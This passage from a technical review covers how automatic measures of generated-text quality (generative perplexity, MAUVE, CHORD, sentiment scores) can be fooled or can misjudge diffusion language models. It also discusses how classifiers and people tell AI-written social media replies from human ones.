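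An entropy of 5.93 is above the usual human range, so a careful researcher might have noticed something odd. A shorter list can avoid this. By the same calculation, a list of 240 tokens would have the entropy of human text and a generative perplexity of about 6. Franca and Tong's measurements are consistent with this. Lists with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, which count as far better than human scores on this metric.

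Someone who used the two scores to look for values near the human ones, rather than for the lowest perplexity, would reject the short lists as too predictable and the long one for its entropy. But replacing a few of the repeated words with random ones would make a short list harder to predict, raising its perplexity towards 17 without making it any more readable.

Generative perplexity is more useful when nobody is exploiting it. Across twelve trained generators, Franca and Tong found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the score and the preferences of a language model that compared the texts. The correlation fell to 0.46 when they included the four untrained samplers. So the score can be a fair guide to fluency among models that already write more or less grammatical English. Even then it is fragile, since Pynadath and colleagues could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models by slightly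 changing their sampling temperatures. Generative perplexity and entropy are still used together, for instance in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026), which warns that neither higher nor lower entropy is enough to show that text is better.

### Comparing whole collections

By contrast, the last column of the table shows that MAUVE, which measures overlap with human text, is near 0 for all four samplers. This is partly because generative perplexity depends only on how likely the generated texts are under the scoring model, while MAUVE also falls when human texts have no counterpart among the generated ones. A generator that repeats one list has no counterpart for any of the human texts.

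A measure can exploit this with very little linguistic knowledge. In the October revision, Franca and Tong fitted one compression program to generated text and another to human text, and compared how many bits each needed to encode new human text. The programs use at most the previous two and a half bytes, which is less than most words. Even so, the program fitted to the Periodic list needed 5.94 more bits per byte than the one fitted to human text, while those fitted to the trained generators' output needed at most 0.48 more. Franca and Tong point out that the same comparison could not detect an incoherent story made of normal sentences.

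This counts in favour of comparing whole distributions, but the samplers are easy cases. The separation is also less clean than Franca and Tong describe. In their June results, a trained model that produces its whole text in a single step had a MAUVE of 0.016, hardly more than the phrase bank. That model did worse than the Periodic list on another of their distributional measures, which compares how generated and human texts would change a language model's weights in training. A very low score on such a measure is good evidence that text is unlike human text, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the text is nonsense or just poor. Franca and Tong left the four samplers out of their human ratings because they considered the incoherence obvious, and few readers of the samples would disagree.

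### Eight statistics and one reader

Fountzoulas was not trying to fool anyone. The aim was to build very small language models that run offline, and to measure whether their output reads like text without asking a large model to judge it. The instrument for this, called FORM DISTANCE, at first combined eight statistics of a passage:

- the share of its content words that are distinct
- the share of its three-word sequences that are distinct
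- the similarity in meaning between its opening third and its closing third
- the similarity in meaning between neighbouring chunks of ten words
- the share of content words in the closing third that have not appeared before
- the average log-probability of neighbouring word pairs, from counts in a corpus
- how quickly chunks drift apart in meaning as the distance between them grows
- the share of neighbouring word pairs that never occur in the corpus

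The eight values place a passage at a point in an eight-dimensional space, and 400 human passages from Wikipedia form a cloud there. FORM DISTANCE is based on the Mahalanobis distance from the cloud's centre μ,

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where Σ is the covariance of the human values. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more on a statistic where people differ little. Fountzoulas then scaled the result so that new human passages score 1.0.

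Unlike generative perplexity, this distance penalises departures in both directions. Fountzoulas kept a statistic only if two crude fakes, a jumble of plausible word pairs and a single phrase repeated endlessly, both fell outside the human range on it. A repeated word list like Franca and Tong's would probably have fallen outside that range too.

The text that passed came from a model with about 3 million parameters, a fiftieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. With cautious decoding (the 40 most likely tokens and a temperature of 0.9), the model kept repeating safe phrases. Fountzoulas tried twelve settings. With the 1,000 most likely tokens and a temperature of 1.15, the repetition disappeared and the text scored 1.002 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06). That score is human by the instrument's standard, but a human reader called the passages word salad.

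The fault was that the model joined pairs of words that do occur together into triples that make no sense. A phrase like "credit card game show business trip" has the same defect, because each neighbouring pair is familiar but most of the triples are not. One of the eight statistics already used three-word sequences, but it measured only whether the passage repeated them, so a nonsensical triple that occurred once counted as variety.

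Fountzoulas added a ninth statistic, the share of three-word sequences that never occur in the corpus. The model's passages were 2.7 standard deviations above the human average on this statistic, and their overall score rose to 1.52 (interval 1.45 to 1.58).

The evidence for this episode is thin because it comes from one author, one small model and one reader's verdict. Fountzoulas reports no ratings that would show how many passages were bad or whether other readers agreed. One clear case still shows that human values on all eight statistics do not guarantee readable text, but not how often this happens with larger models, which make fewer mistakes over three words. Perhaps the most useful detail is that a search over ordinary decoding settings found the text without anyone designing it to cheat.

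### Whether the repairs can end

Adding a statistic excludes text that differs from human text on the new measurement, but text that matches on every measurement still passes. Fountzoulas tested the ninth statistic with a new fake, made by chaining together triples from the corpus, which produces passages like "at the end of the day before the war on drugs". The instrument rejected this fake, but it failed the ninth statistic because it contained almost no unseen triples, whereas people invent some. A generator could avoid that by adding new triples at the human rate, without making its text any more sensible.

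One could also count sequences of four or five words, but the longer the sequences, the fewer of those in a new human passage will appear in the training corpus. The model's vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion different triples and ten thousand trillion sequences of four, while the corpus has only about 2 million words. Eventually nearly all the sequences in both human text and word salad are missing from the corpus, and the statistic no longer separates the two.

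Franca and Tong had a similar problem when they tried to fix generative perplexity. Subtracting H(G) would leave only the divergence, but nobody can estimate H(G) from about a thousand long texts. Practically every text from a real model is different, so the sample looks the same whether the model could write thousands of texts or billions. Franca and Tong therefore estimated the entropy at each position of the text instead, and divided the score by the exponential of that entropy. This removed the advantage of the Periodic list, which has the same token at each position every time. But Mirror then scored better than every trained diffusion model. Its tokens vary from text to text, so it counts as diverse under the correction, even though the second half of each text only copies the first.

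Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, give a more general answer using a collection of tests, each of which assigns a text a number between 0 and 1. They consider the largest average difference between generated and human texts on any test in the collection. If the collection is simple enough, a finite sample of human text is enough to estimate this difference to any desired precision. If the collection includes every possible yes-or-no test, the largest difference is the total variation distance, which limits the gap in acceptance. In that case, no method can reliably pick the closer of two models from a finite sample. The best guarantee is that the chosen model is at most about three times as far from human text as the other. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even this guarantee is impossible, because events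 too rare to appear in the sample can determine its value.

A developer can therefore be confident about a fixed list of statistics, but cannot extend the list to cover every possible difference from human text. Acceptance is easier to estimate because it is a single test. About 400 independent yes-or-no verdicts give the acceptance rate to within five percentage points, whatever the text is like. But people have to read the passages, which the statistics were supposed to make unnecessary.

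Fountzoulas's own procedure still needs such a reader to keep checking the text, because it turns each disagreement between the instrument and a person into a new statistic. After the repair, Fountzoulas had the small model insert phrases from its training corpus as it wrote, and the score improved from 1.52 to 1.14. Every triple inside a copied phrase occurs in the corpus, so the phrases lower the ninth statistic whether or not the passage makes sense. Fountzoulas reports no human reading of the new text.

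## Diffusion language models that score close to human text and read as incoherent

MAUVE compares whole collections of text, which was enough to expose Franca and Tong's word lists, whose scores were near 0. It works less well on text made of ordinary sentences. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured two diffusion language models whose MAUVE scores were close to that of human text and higher than those of two GPT-2 models. Readers who did not know the sources nearly always preferred human text to the diffusion models' output, but had no clear preference between human text and GPT-2's.

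### From noise to text

A diffusion language model starts from noise and turns it into text over many steps. Franca and Tong describe two kinds. A discrete model begins with a row of blanks or random tokens and fills in or replaces some of them at each step. A continuous model begins with random vectors, moves them step by step towards vectors that stand for words, and converts them into tokens at the end. Both kinds can change many positions at once, so they may need fewer steps than the text has tokens. But when a discrete model fills two blanks in the same step, neither choice can depend on the other. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit, the model may write "Los York".

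### How MAUVE compares two collections

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) wanted a single number that falls both when a model writes things people would not write and when it never writes things people do write. They run every human and generated text through GPT-2 large and keep the vector that the network computes at the last token. They pool the vectors from both collections and use the k-means algorithm to sort them into clusters of similar vectors, 500 by default. P(j) is the share of human texts in cluster j, and Q(j) is the share of generated texts in that cluster.

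Comparing P and Q directly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence can give an infinite result, because some clusters may contain human texts and no generated ones. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare each list with a mixture of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. Each λ gives one point on a curve:

x = exp(−5 · KL(Q‖R_λ))

y = exp(−5 · KL(P‖R_λ))

MAUVE is the area under a curve. The curve's x values fall when the generator produces kinds of text that people rarely write, and its y values fall when the generator misses kinds that people often write.

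If P and Q are equal, both coordinates and the area are always 1. If human texts divide evenly between two clusters and all the generated texts fall into one of them, the area is about 0.28. If the human and generated texts share no clusters, x = (1 − λ)⁵ and y = λ⁵, and the area is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is the lowest possible score, and Franca and Tong's Periodic list received it.

The clusters limit what MAUVE can measure. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, divide the divergence between two distributions of texts into a part between clusters and a part within them:

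KL(p‖q) = KL(p_c‖q_c) + KL(p(text | cluster)‖q(text | cluster))

MAUVE does not measure differences between texts in the same cluster, so replacing a coherent text with an incoherent one from the same cluster does not change the score. How often this happens depends on the vectors used to cluster the texts. Pimentel and colleagues found that reordering a text's sentences noticeably affected its cluster, while deleting every "a" and "the" hardly did. They also found that older divergences could work as well as MAUVE's new curve when applied to the same clusters, and concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons".

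In 2021 the evidence that MAUVE worked looked strong. Pillutla and colleagues asked 214 crowd workers to compare continuations of the same opening, written by people or generated by four sizes of GPT-2, each with two decoding methods. Across the eight GPT-2 settings, the rank correlation between MAUVE and the workers' choices was 0.95 for which text was more human-like, 0.86 for which made more sense and 0.81 for which was more interesting. But all eight settings used one family of left-to-right models, and the workers read at most 256 tokens, while MAUVE scored texts of up to 1,024.

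Developers of diffusion models have since adopted the MAUVE score. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) describes it as a balance between quality and diversity that cannot be "hacked" by adjusting the sampling. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) warns, however, that MAUVE may improve even when a sampler still has substantial errors.

### What readers preferred

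Liu and colleagues generated ten sets of 500 texts with each of six models. SEDD and MDLM are discrete diffusion models, LangFlow and ELF-L are continuous diffusion models, and GPT-2 medium and large generate text from left to right, here with nucleus sampling. For a blind reading test, they paired ten texts from each model with human texts of similar length, 120 to 190 tokens (roughly 90 to 140 words). Two annotators independently chose the better and more coherent text in each pair, or called a tie.

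| Source | MAUVE | Human text preferred | Generated text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (a second collection) | 0.95 | – | – |
| SEDD | 0.89 | 80% | 15% |
| MDLM | 0.87 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.81 | 50% | 35% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.77 | 45% | 30% |
| LangFlow | 0.65 | 95% | 0% |
| ELF-L | 0.09 | 80% | 20% |

Annotators chose the human text in 88.8% of judgements involving the four diffusion models and the generated text in 8.8%. For the two GPT-2 models, they chose the human text in only 47.5% and the generated text in 32.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the human text's share is 80% to 96% for the diffusion models and 28% to 65% for GPT-2. The two groups clearly differ, but ten pairs per model are too few to rank the individual models. The annotators agreed on 49 of the 60 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement.

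SEDD had the highest MAUVE score of the six models. One of its texts contains the lines "She's popular and she's popular. My daughter loves them, they're tough." The grammar is passable, but the text never explains who "they" are, and the repetition adds nothing. Liu and colleagues chose this excerpt to illustrate a fault, but Franca and Tong picked their samples at random, and the one from MDLM is no better. In it, somebody's "death saw a delayed renewal of trials for trial".

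Model size may explain part of the readers' preference. SEDD, MDLM and LangFlow have about 170 million parameters, while the GPT-2 models have 355 and 774 million. But ELF-L has 652 million, and readers still preferred human text to its output in 80% of judgements. Size also can't explain why the models that produced worse text had higher MAUVE scores.

The way the researchers cut the texts may have contributed. They computed MAUVE on 512-token windows, and a window of human text can contain the end of one web page and the beginning of another, so sudden changes of topic are normal in the reference collection. In the reading test, each human text came from a single page, so a sudden change of topic was a sign of generated text.

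Changing the sampling can also raise MAUVE, contrary to what *Gumbel Distillation* assumes. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 medium continued 128-token openings from human texts. Its MAUVE was 0.80 with nucleus sampling and 0.94 with a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely words much more common. Human continuations scored 0.92. These figures are rough because they come from 80 texts on each side, sorted into about eight clusters.

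### Contradictions and harmless paraphrases

To find out which faults a measure responds to, Liu and colleagues damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways. Four of the methods used a language model to rewrite up to three sentences so that they contradicted another sentence, reversed a cause and its effect, went off topic, or did not follow from what came before. In one damaged passage, a remark about a man's suicide continues "but the moon is made of green cheese". The other five methods used simple rules to reorder sentences, shuffle the words within them, repeat them, or replace them with sentences from other documents or from diffusion models.

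A measure that responds to a contradiction may only be responding to the new wording. As a control, the same language model paraphrased up to three sentences in each passage without changing their meaning. If a measure tracks coherence, it should change more for the contradictions than for the paraphrases.

The researchers put all the measures on one scale by first comparing undamaged human collections with each other. If these comparisons have a mean of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀, a collection of edited passages at distance s from human text gets

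z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

A z of 3 means the edited passages are three standard deviations further from human text than another human collection usually is. The researchers replaced the MAUVE score with a related divergence over the same clusters, because the MAUVE score barely changes near its minimum.

The table shows z for some of the edits at their highest severity. The second column uses vectors from ELECTRA instead of GPT-2. ELECTRA is a network trained to spot words that do not belong in a text. The last column shows CHORD, the measure Liu and colleagues propose.

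| Edit | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with ELECTRA | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 |
| Reversed cause and effect | 23.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 |
| Sentences in a new order | 24.5 | 13.7 | 358 |
| Shuffled words | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9 | 76.2 | 1,082 |

With GPT-2's vectors, contradictions changed MAUVE no more than paraphrases did. The size of the change probably has little to do with meaning. When the language model paraphrased one sentence per passage instead of three, z was 27.8, almost the same as with three. Contradicting one sentence gave 32.2, more than contradicting three. The editing may have moved the passages to other clusters for some other reason, perhaps by changing punctuation or spacing. Shuffling the words in every sentence, which makes a passage nearly unreadable, gave a z of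 only 1.1.

An earlier experiment suggests why. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten consecutive tokens in each human text with random ones. Random tokens at the start lowered MAUVE only from 0.961 to 0.949. In the middle they lowered it to 0.898, and at the end to 0.005. MAUVE uses GPT-2's vector at the last token, which He and colleagues found depends mostly on nearby tokens. When they used vectors from RoBERTa instead, random tokens in any position lowered the score to 0.1 or less.

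Using ELECTRA's vectors corrected much of this. Paraphrases now had little effect, while shuffled words and reordered sentences had a large one. But contradictions and paraphrases still gave nearly the same z. To notice a contradiction, a reader has to remember an earlier claim and compare it with a later one, and ELECTRA's vectors apparently contain little information about how separate claims relate.

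### How CHORD works

CHORD gets its vectors from Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and newer language model. Liu and colleagues insert each text into a fixed prompt, which says that the passage, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". They take the vector of 5,120 numbers at the prompt's last token, from the model's third-to-last layer, without having the model generate the word. To predict a suitable next word, the model has to combine information from the whole passage at that token, and the prompt directs it towards coherence.

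The second step compares the two collections of vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

Here σ is the median distance between human texts, so a typical pair of human texts has a similarity of about 0.61. CHORD is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = mean k(g, g′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 · mean k(g, r)

where g and g′ are generated texts and r and r′ are human texts. The three averages correspond to the self-variability, human variability and cross-variability that Giulianelli and colleagues measured. If k were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, MMD² would be the sum Σ (p(y) − q(y))², as in the argument about identical replies. A graded similarity makes the comparison usable when no two texts are identical.

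The CHORD distance from the reference human text (multiplied by 100) was 0.17 for the second human collection, 19.8 for GPT-2 large, 28.4 for GPT-2 medium, and between 51 and 58 for the four diffusion models. These groups match the annotators' choices, but a large distance does not mean that people would reject a text. GPT-2 large is more than a hundred times as far from the reference as the second human collection is, yet the annotators did not clearly prefer human text to it.

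The damage test also suits CHORD particularly well, since the researchers damaged the same property that CHORD is prompted to assess. They also edited the passages with another Qwen model, so CHORD might have been detecting that family's style. When they repeated the edits with a Mistral model, CHORD still separated 11 of 12 kinds and severities of rewriting from paraphrase, up from 10 with the Qwen edits. Reversed causes remained the hardest to detect, and CHORD could not reliably tell them from paraphrase when only one sentence per passage reversed a cause.

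### Vectors and distance formulas

CHORD differs from MAUVE in both its vectors and its distance formula. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues combined four kinds of vectors with four formulas. CHORD's formula with GPT-2's vectors distinguished paraphrase from only three of the nine kinds of damage. The vectors from the coherence prompt distinguished it from all nine, even with MAUVE's clusters. The formula mainly affected how many texts the comparison needed.

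Franca and Tong came to a similar conclusion with other networks and formulas. Changing the formula while keeping the vectors fixed barely affected the ranking of 16 generators (average rank correlation 0.97), but changing the vectors moved one diffusion model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. This is expected from the data-processing inequality, since no formula can recover a difference that the vectors have lost.

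Pillutla and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2021, when they replaced GPT-2's vectors with RoBERTa's and their rankings barely changed (a correlation of 0.99). They were comparing left-to-right models of different sizes and with different decoding methods, and the worse settings probably had faults that showed up in both kinds of vectors. A later paper, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), treats the choice of vectors as more important and reports poor results for features based on short word sequences.

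The coherence prompt helps only if the language model can follow it. With Qwen3.5-27B, it separated 38 of 40 combinations of damage and severity from paraphrase, while averaging the vectors over an unprompted text separated 26. With the largest GPT-2, the prompt separated only 2 and averaging separated 18. A developer therefore can't simply add the prompt to an existing measure. With a capable model, other prompts can direct the comparison to other qualities. Liu and colleagues tried this for safety and for whether an answer agrees with its source.

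The prompt also made the vectors depend less on a text's last words. The researchers put an off-topic sentence at the start or the end of otherwise normal passages and computed vectors with a smaller Qwen model. The vectors' response to the sentence was 16.4 times as large at the end as at the start without a prompt, and 1.7 times as large with the coherence prompt.

### The 2021 judgements again

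Liu and colleagues also compared each measure with the crowd workers' judgements from 2021, this time applying it to the 256-token texts the workers had read. The table gives the rank correlations across the same eight GPT-2 settings.

| Question to the workers | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with ELECTRA | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text makes more sense? | −0.19 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Which is more human-like? | −0.21 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
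| Which is more interesting? | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Eight settings form 28 pairs. CHORD ranked 27 of these pairs in the same order as the workers' judgments of sense, MAUVE with ELECTRA ranked 25 the same way, and MAUVE with GPT-2 ranked 14, the number expected by chance. The two-pair difference between CHORD and MAUVE with ELECTRA is too small to show which is better.

Another reason to be cautious about ELECTRA's good result is that its vectors barely distinguished contradictions from paraphrases, yet ranked the GPT-2 settings almost as the workers did. A small model with poor decoding tends to make many kinds of mistakes at once, so a measure can rank it low without responding to the mistakes that bother readers most. Such a measure could fail on a generator whose only weakness is contradiction. A high correlation across a few related systems is therefore weaker evidence than the damage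 test, which introduces one kind of damage at a time.

GPT-2's vectors gave a poor result here, but the original study found a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings of whether the text made sense. Liu and colleagues used shorter texts and about 600 per setting, compared with 5,000 in the original study. With these samples, the eight MAUVE scores were close together, so small differences determined their order.

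### Length and sample size

MAUVE scores can change abruptly with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues cut the same generated texts at different limits, always at the end of a sentence. When the limit rose from 384 to 512 tokens, ELF-L's score fell from 0.73 to 0.06, while GPT-2 large's rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Adding up to 128 tokens is unlikely to have made ELF-L's writing so much worse.

SEDD and MDLM had higher MAUVE scores than both GPT-2 models at all five lengths, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, so their high scores do not depend on a particular length limit. By CHORD, human text was closest to the reference at every length, followed by GPT-2 and then the diffusion models, whose order relative to each other changed.

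MAUVE also depends on the number of texts. Franca and Tong found that every trained generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that the gap between the best and the worst on web text was 0.36 with 128 texts and 0.62 with 1,024. With fewer texts there are fewer clusters, so different texts are more likely to fall into the same one.

MAUVE scores from different studies are hard to compare. MDLM scored 0.87 in Liu and colleagues' study and 0.83 in Franca and Tong's. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), which compared 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 human ones, it scored about 0.01, close to the lowest possible value. A larger sample lowers the score, but probably not this far, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

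### Readers of 35-word openings

Franca and Tong also collected human judgements, and theirs were much kinder to some diffusion models. Nine raters compared the first 35 words of texts from twelve trained generators and from people. The researchers converted 300 choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of D points means an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two diffusion models, ELF-M (1,628) and Plaid (1,594), rated above real text (1,555). At these ratings, ELF-M would be expected to win about 60% of comparisons with real text, and Plaid about 56%.

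The leads are too small to show that readers prefer these models to people. Each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons, which by a rough calculation leaves each rating uncertain by about 100 points in either direction, more than either lead. Franca and Tong also treat the ratings as broad tiers. Still, the raters did not reject these two models the way Liu and colleagues' annotators rejected the diffusion models they read.

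A likely reason is that the excerpts are short. Thirty-five words are often only one or two sentences, which leaves little room for a contradiction or a change of topic. If one in five transitions between sentences makes no sense, a two-sentence excerpt has a 20% chance of a visible break, while a six-sentence passage, with five transitions, has a 67% chance. A short excerpt can also make human text look worse. One of Franca and Tong's human samples begins mid-sentence, with "before I headed out", and a reader who saw only its opening might take this for a fault.

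LangFlow appears in both studies. On 35-word openings, it was rated 1,552, almost the same as real text. On passages of 120 to 190 tokens, human text won 19 of 20 judgements against it and tied the other. The samples are small and the two groups may have used different generation settings, but the contrast is what one would expect if readers need several sentences to notice incoherence.

Judgements of whole texts support the same conclusion. Franca and Tong had Nemotron, a large language model, judge the full generations, which ran up to 1,024 tokens. Its choices put real text 527 points ahead of Plaid and 736 ahead of ELF-M. A 527-point lead corresponds to winning about 95% of comparisons. Both the judge and the text length changed, so this does not prove that people would also change their minds if they read further.

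Liu and colleagues did not test Plaid, which has 1.3 billion parameters, or ELF-M, so their results do not show that all diffusion models write incoherently. The two studies do agree on SEDD and MDLM, which had the highest MAUVE of the diffusion models Liu and colleagues tested. Franca and Tong's raters ranked these two models last, even though the raters read only 35 words.

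## Social media replies and the measurement of affect

Many comments on social media are about as short as the 35-word openings that Franca and Tong's raters read. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) found in *AI-human hybrid conversations* that human comments in a sample of Reddit threads averaged 34 words. A reply that short has little room to contradict itself, but it can easily have the wrong tone. Tone is part of affect, the emotion or attitude that a text expresses. Affect is one of the qualities that Giulianelli and colleagues suggested measuring, and it differs persistently between generated and human replies on social media, although readers often miss the difference.

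### Three ways to score affect

The simplest instrument is a word list. VADER, a common one, assigns each listed word a valence, which is positive for pleasant words and negative for unpleasant ones. According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the valences in a text, adjusts them by rules and normalises the total to between −1 and +1. For a total of s, the score is

c = s / √(s² + 15)

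The sentence "I like this, it's fun" contains "like" (+1.5) and "fun" (+2.3), so s is 3.8 and c is 0.70. Researchers who want a label instead of a number have to choose cut-offs. The documentation gives ±0.5 as typical, but *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses ±0.05, so a text that scores 0.3 is neutral under the first cut-off and positive under the second.

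Emotion classifiers are neural networks trained on texts labeled with emotions such as joy, anger or sadness. They process the words in order and output a label for the whole text. Researchers can also ask a large language model for a rating. Smirnov and colleagues prompted several models to label a post "negative", "neutral" or "positive", and gave them only the post. A prompt can also include the surrounding conversation, which a word list can't use.

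Smirnov and colleagues tested all three kinds of instrument on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag their posts with their own mood. Every kind had a higher error rate on men's posts than on women's. Human readers also did worse with men's writing in a smaller dataset, where the majority label of five annotators was wrong for 23% of events described by men and 18% of those described by women.

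A classifier can show a difference in affect where none exists if its error rates differ between human and generated posts. Suppose people and a chatbot express sadness equally often, but the classifier misses 40% of the people's sad posts and only 25% of the chatbot's, because the chatbot names the feeling more openly. The chatbot will appear to express sadness 25% more often, since 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. Language models used as raters are also biased. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models with human annotators and found that three overreported disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points.

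### The computational Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text with both. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues replaced the person with a classifier. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 users on Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine models with downloadable weights then imitated those users, writing one-sentence replies to the same messages the users had answered. Most had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion.

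The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to separate the generated replies from an equal number of human ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tried five ways of making the replies more human-like, each adding something to the one before:

- a plain request for a short reply
- a description of the user's interests and style
- ten of the user's earlier replies
- relevant passages from the user's earlier posts
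- further training of the model on replies from the platform

The classifier's accuracy never fell below 85% when models were given only the description, which Pagan and colleagues treat as the state of the art. The best set-up for each model typically lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to between 75% and 85% for base models. Providing the earlier replies and the relevant passages consistently made the generated text harder to detect, while the description had almost no effect. Further training often made base models easier to detect, although it helped models already trained to follow instructions.

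The researchers also had each model write 20 candidate replies to every message. A second classifier, using countable features such as word length and sentiment, picked the candidate that looked most human. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues put the remaining accuracy at 70–80%.

These figures give a minimum for e, the total variation distance between human and generated text. With equal numbers of both, no classifier's accuracy can exceed (1 + e) / 2, so an accuracy of 70% requires an e of at least 0.4, and 80% requires at least 0.6. These minimums apply to replies pooled across messages, because BERT's input did not include the messages they answered.

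### How much of the difference is affect

Pagan and colleagues examined which features helped the second classifier identify generated replies. Before calibration, toxicity scores were among the most useful for nearly every model on all three platforms. Word counts in categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism also differed between generated and human replies.

After calibration, average word length became the most useful feature on every platform. Toxicity remained useful and moved up the ranking on X and Reddit, but a feature can move up just because others have become less useful. On X, the number of word categories that often differed fell from 15–20 to seven, and only three models still showed any differences. Pagan and colleagues call affective language "the clearest marker of artificiality", but their results support word length at least as strongly.

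A newer model still writes more positively than people. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit threads. The average VADER sentiment score was 0.14 for people, 0.29 for the model without a persona, and 0.22 for the model with personas built from real users' writing. The personas shortened its comments from 79 words to 36, almost the human average, but closed only about half of the sentiment gap. The generated comments were also less toxic than the human ones. Showing the model 25 human comments before it joined a thread changed its tone only slightly.

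Further training can do more. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared posts by GPT-4o with human posts on X, using a scale from −1 to +1 on which 0 means no difference. Training on tweets moved the difference in offensive language from −0.11 to 0.02 and the difference in emojis from 0.92 to 0.05. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen model wrote more positive replies than people when only prompted, and that further training brought its text closer to human text. Both groups started with models that could already follow instructions. Further training also helped models of this kind in Pagan and colleagues' experiment.

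### Human style and human meaning

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close in meaning a generated reply was to the user's own, using the cosine similarity between the two replies' vectors. The table gives the median similarity for replies prompted with only the user's description, and for two ways of choosing among 20 candidates from the best set-up.

| Replies | X | Bluesky | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
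| Description of the user only | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Candidate that looked most human | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Candidate closest in meaning to the real reply | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The candidates that looked most human were further in meaning from the real replies, and those closest in meaning were not consistently harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human style and human meaning are competing goals, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion. The two selection methods picked the same candidate 5–10% of the time, and two random picks from 20 would match 5% of the time. If a more human style made the right meaning less likely, the methods should have agreed less often than chance. Among these candidates, the two qualities seem nearly unrelated, so a developer who selects for one gets little of the other.

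A low similarity also doesn't make a reply unacceptable. Another person might have answered the same message quite differently, and the table has no row for the similarity between two people's replies. Without this human baseline, which Giulianelli and colleagues used for three of their four tasks, we can't tell whether a median of 0.17 reflects a serious loss of meaning or ordinary variation between people.

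### People judging whole discussions

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) restored human judges to the test. They took Reddit posts from December 2023 on everyday topics such as food, health and relationships, and the discussions below them. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B then rewrote each discussion one comment at a time. The researchers kept the order of the comments and who replied to whom, and told the models roughly how many words each comment should have. They prompted the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas.

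Participants saw the real and the generated discussion side by side and tried to pick the human one. The 203 people who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and were wrong 39% of the time. Their error rate was 34% against GPT-4o and 44% against Llama. Bouleimen and colleagues note that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate traditionally associated with passing Turing's test. But random guessing would give 50% errors, so participants noticed some difference, at least with GPT-4o.

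The discussions had between 1 and 16 comments, and longer ones were not reliably easier to judge. The diffusion models' faults, by contrast, seemed to become visible over several sentences. The participants who did best, with at least 80% correct, mostly cited style when they explained their decisions, and some mentioned formality and politeness. Fewer than 2% mentioned replies that were inappropriate for their context.

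### Why a classifier separates text that people accept

The two tests are hard to compare directly. One used single sentences, mostly from small models, and the other used whole discussions from larger ones. Choosing between two texts is also easier than judging one alone. Under a common statistical model, in which the evidence for each text is normally distributed, 61% correct on pairs corresponds to about 58% on single texts. Dawkins and colleagues measured accuracy on single posts directly. People who saw posts by their further-trained GPT-4o mixed with human ones were right 54% of the time.

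Pagan and colleagues explain the difference this way: people attend to whether a text is plausible on the surface and miss deeper differences in affect and structure. Practice probably matters too, since BERT learned from thousands of labelled replies, while each participant in the Collective Turing Test judged six pairs. A classifier can also combine many weak cues, such as slightly longer words and a slightly warmer tone, none of which would bother a reader. With a persona, GPT-5.2's average sentiment is 0.22, compared with 0.14 for humans, but a single comment that scores 0.22 is ordinary.

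People may also notice a difference and not mind it. If a generator ended every reply with a full stop and people never did, a classifier would always be right and e would be 1, but readers might still accept every reply.

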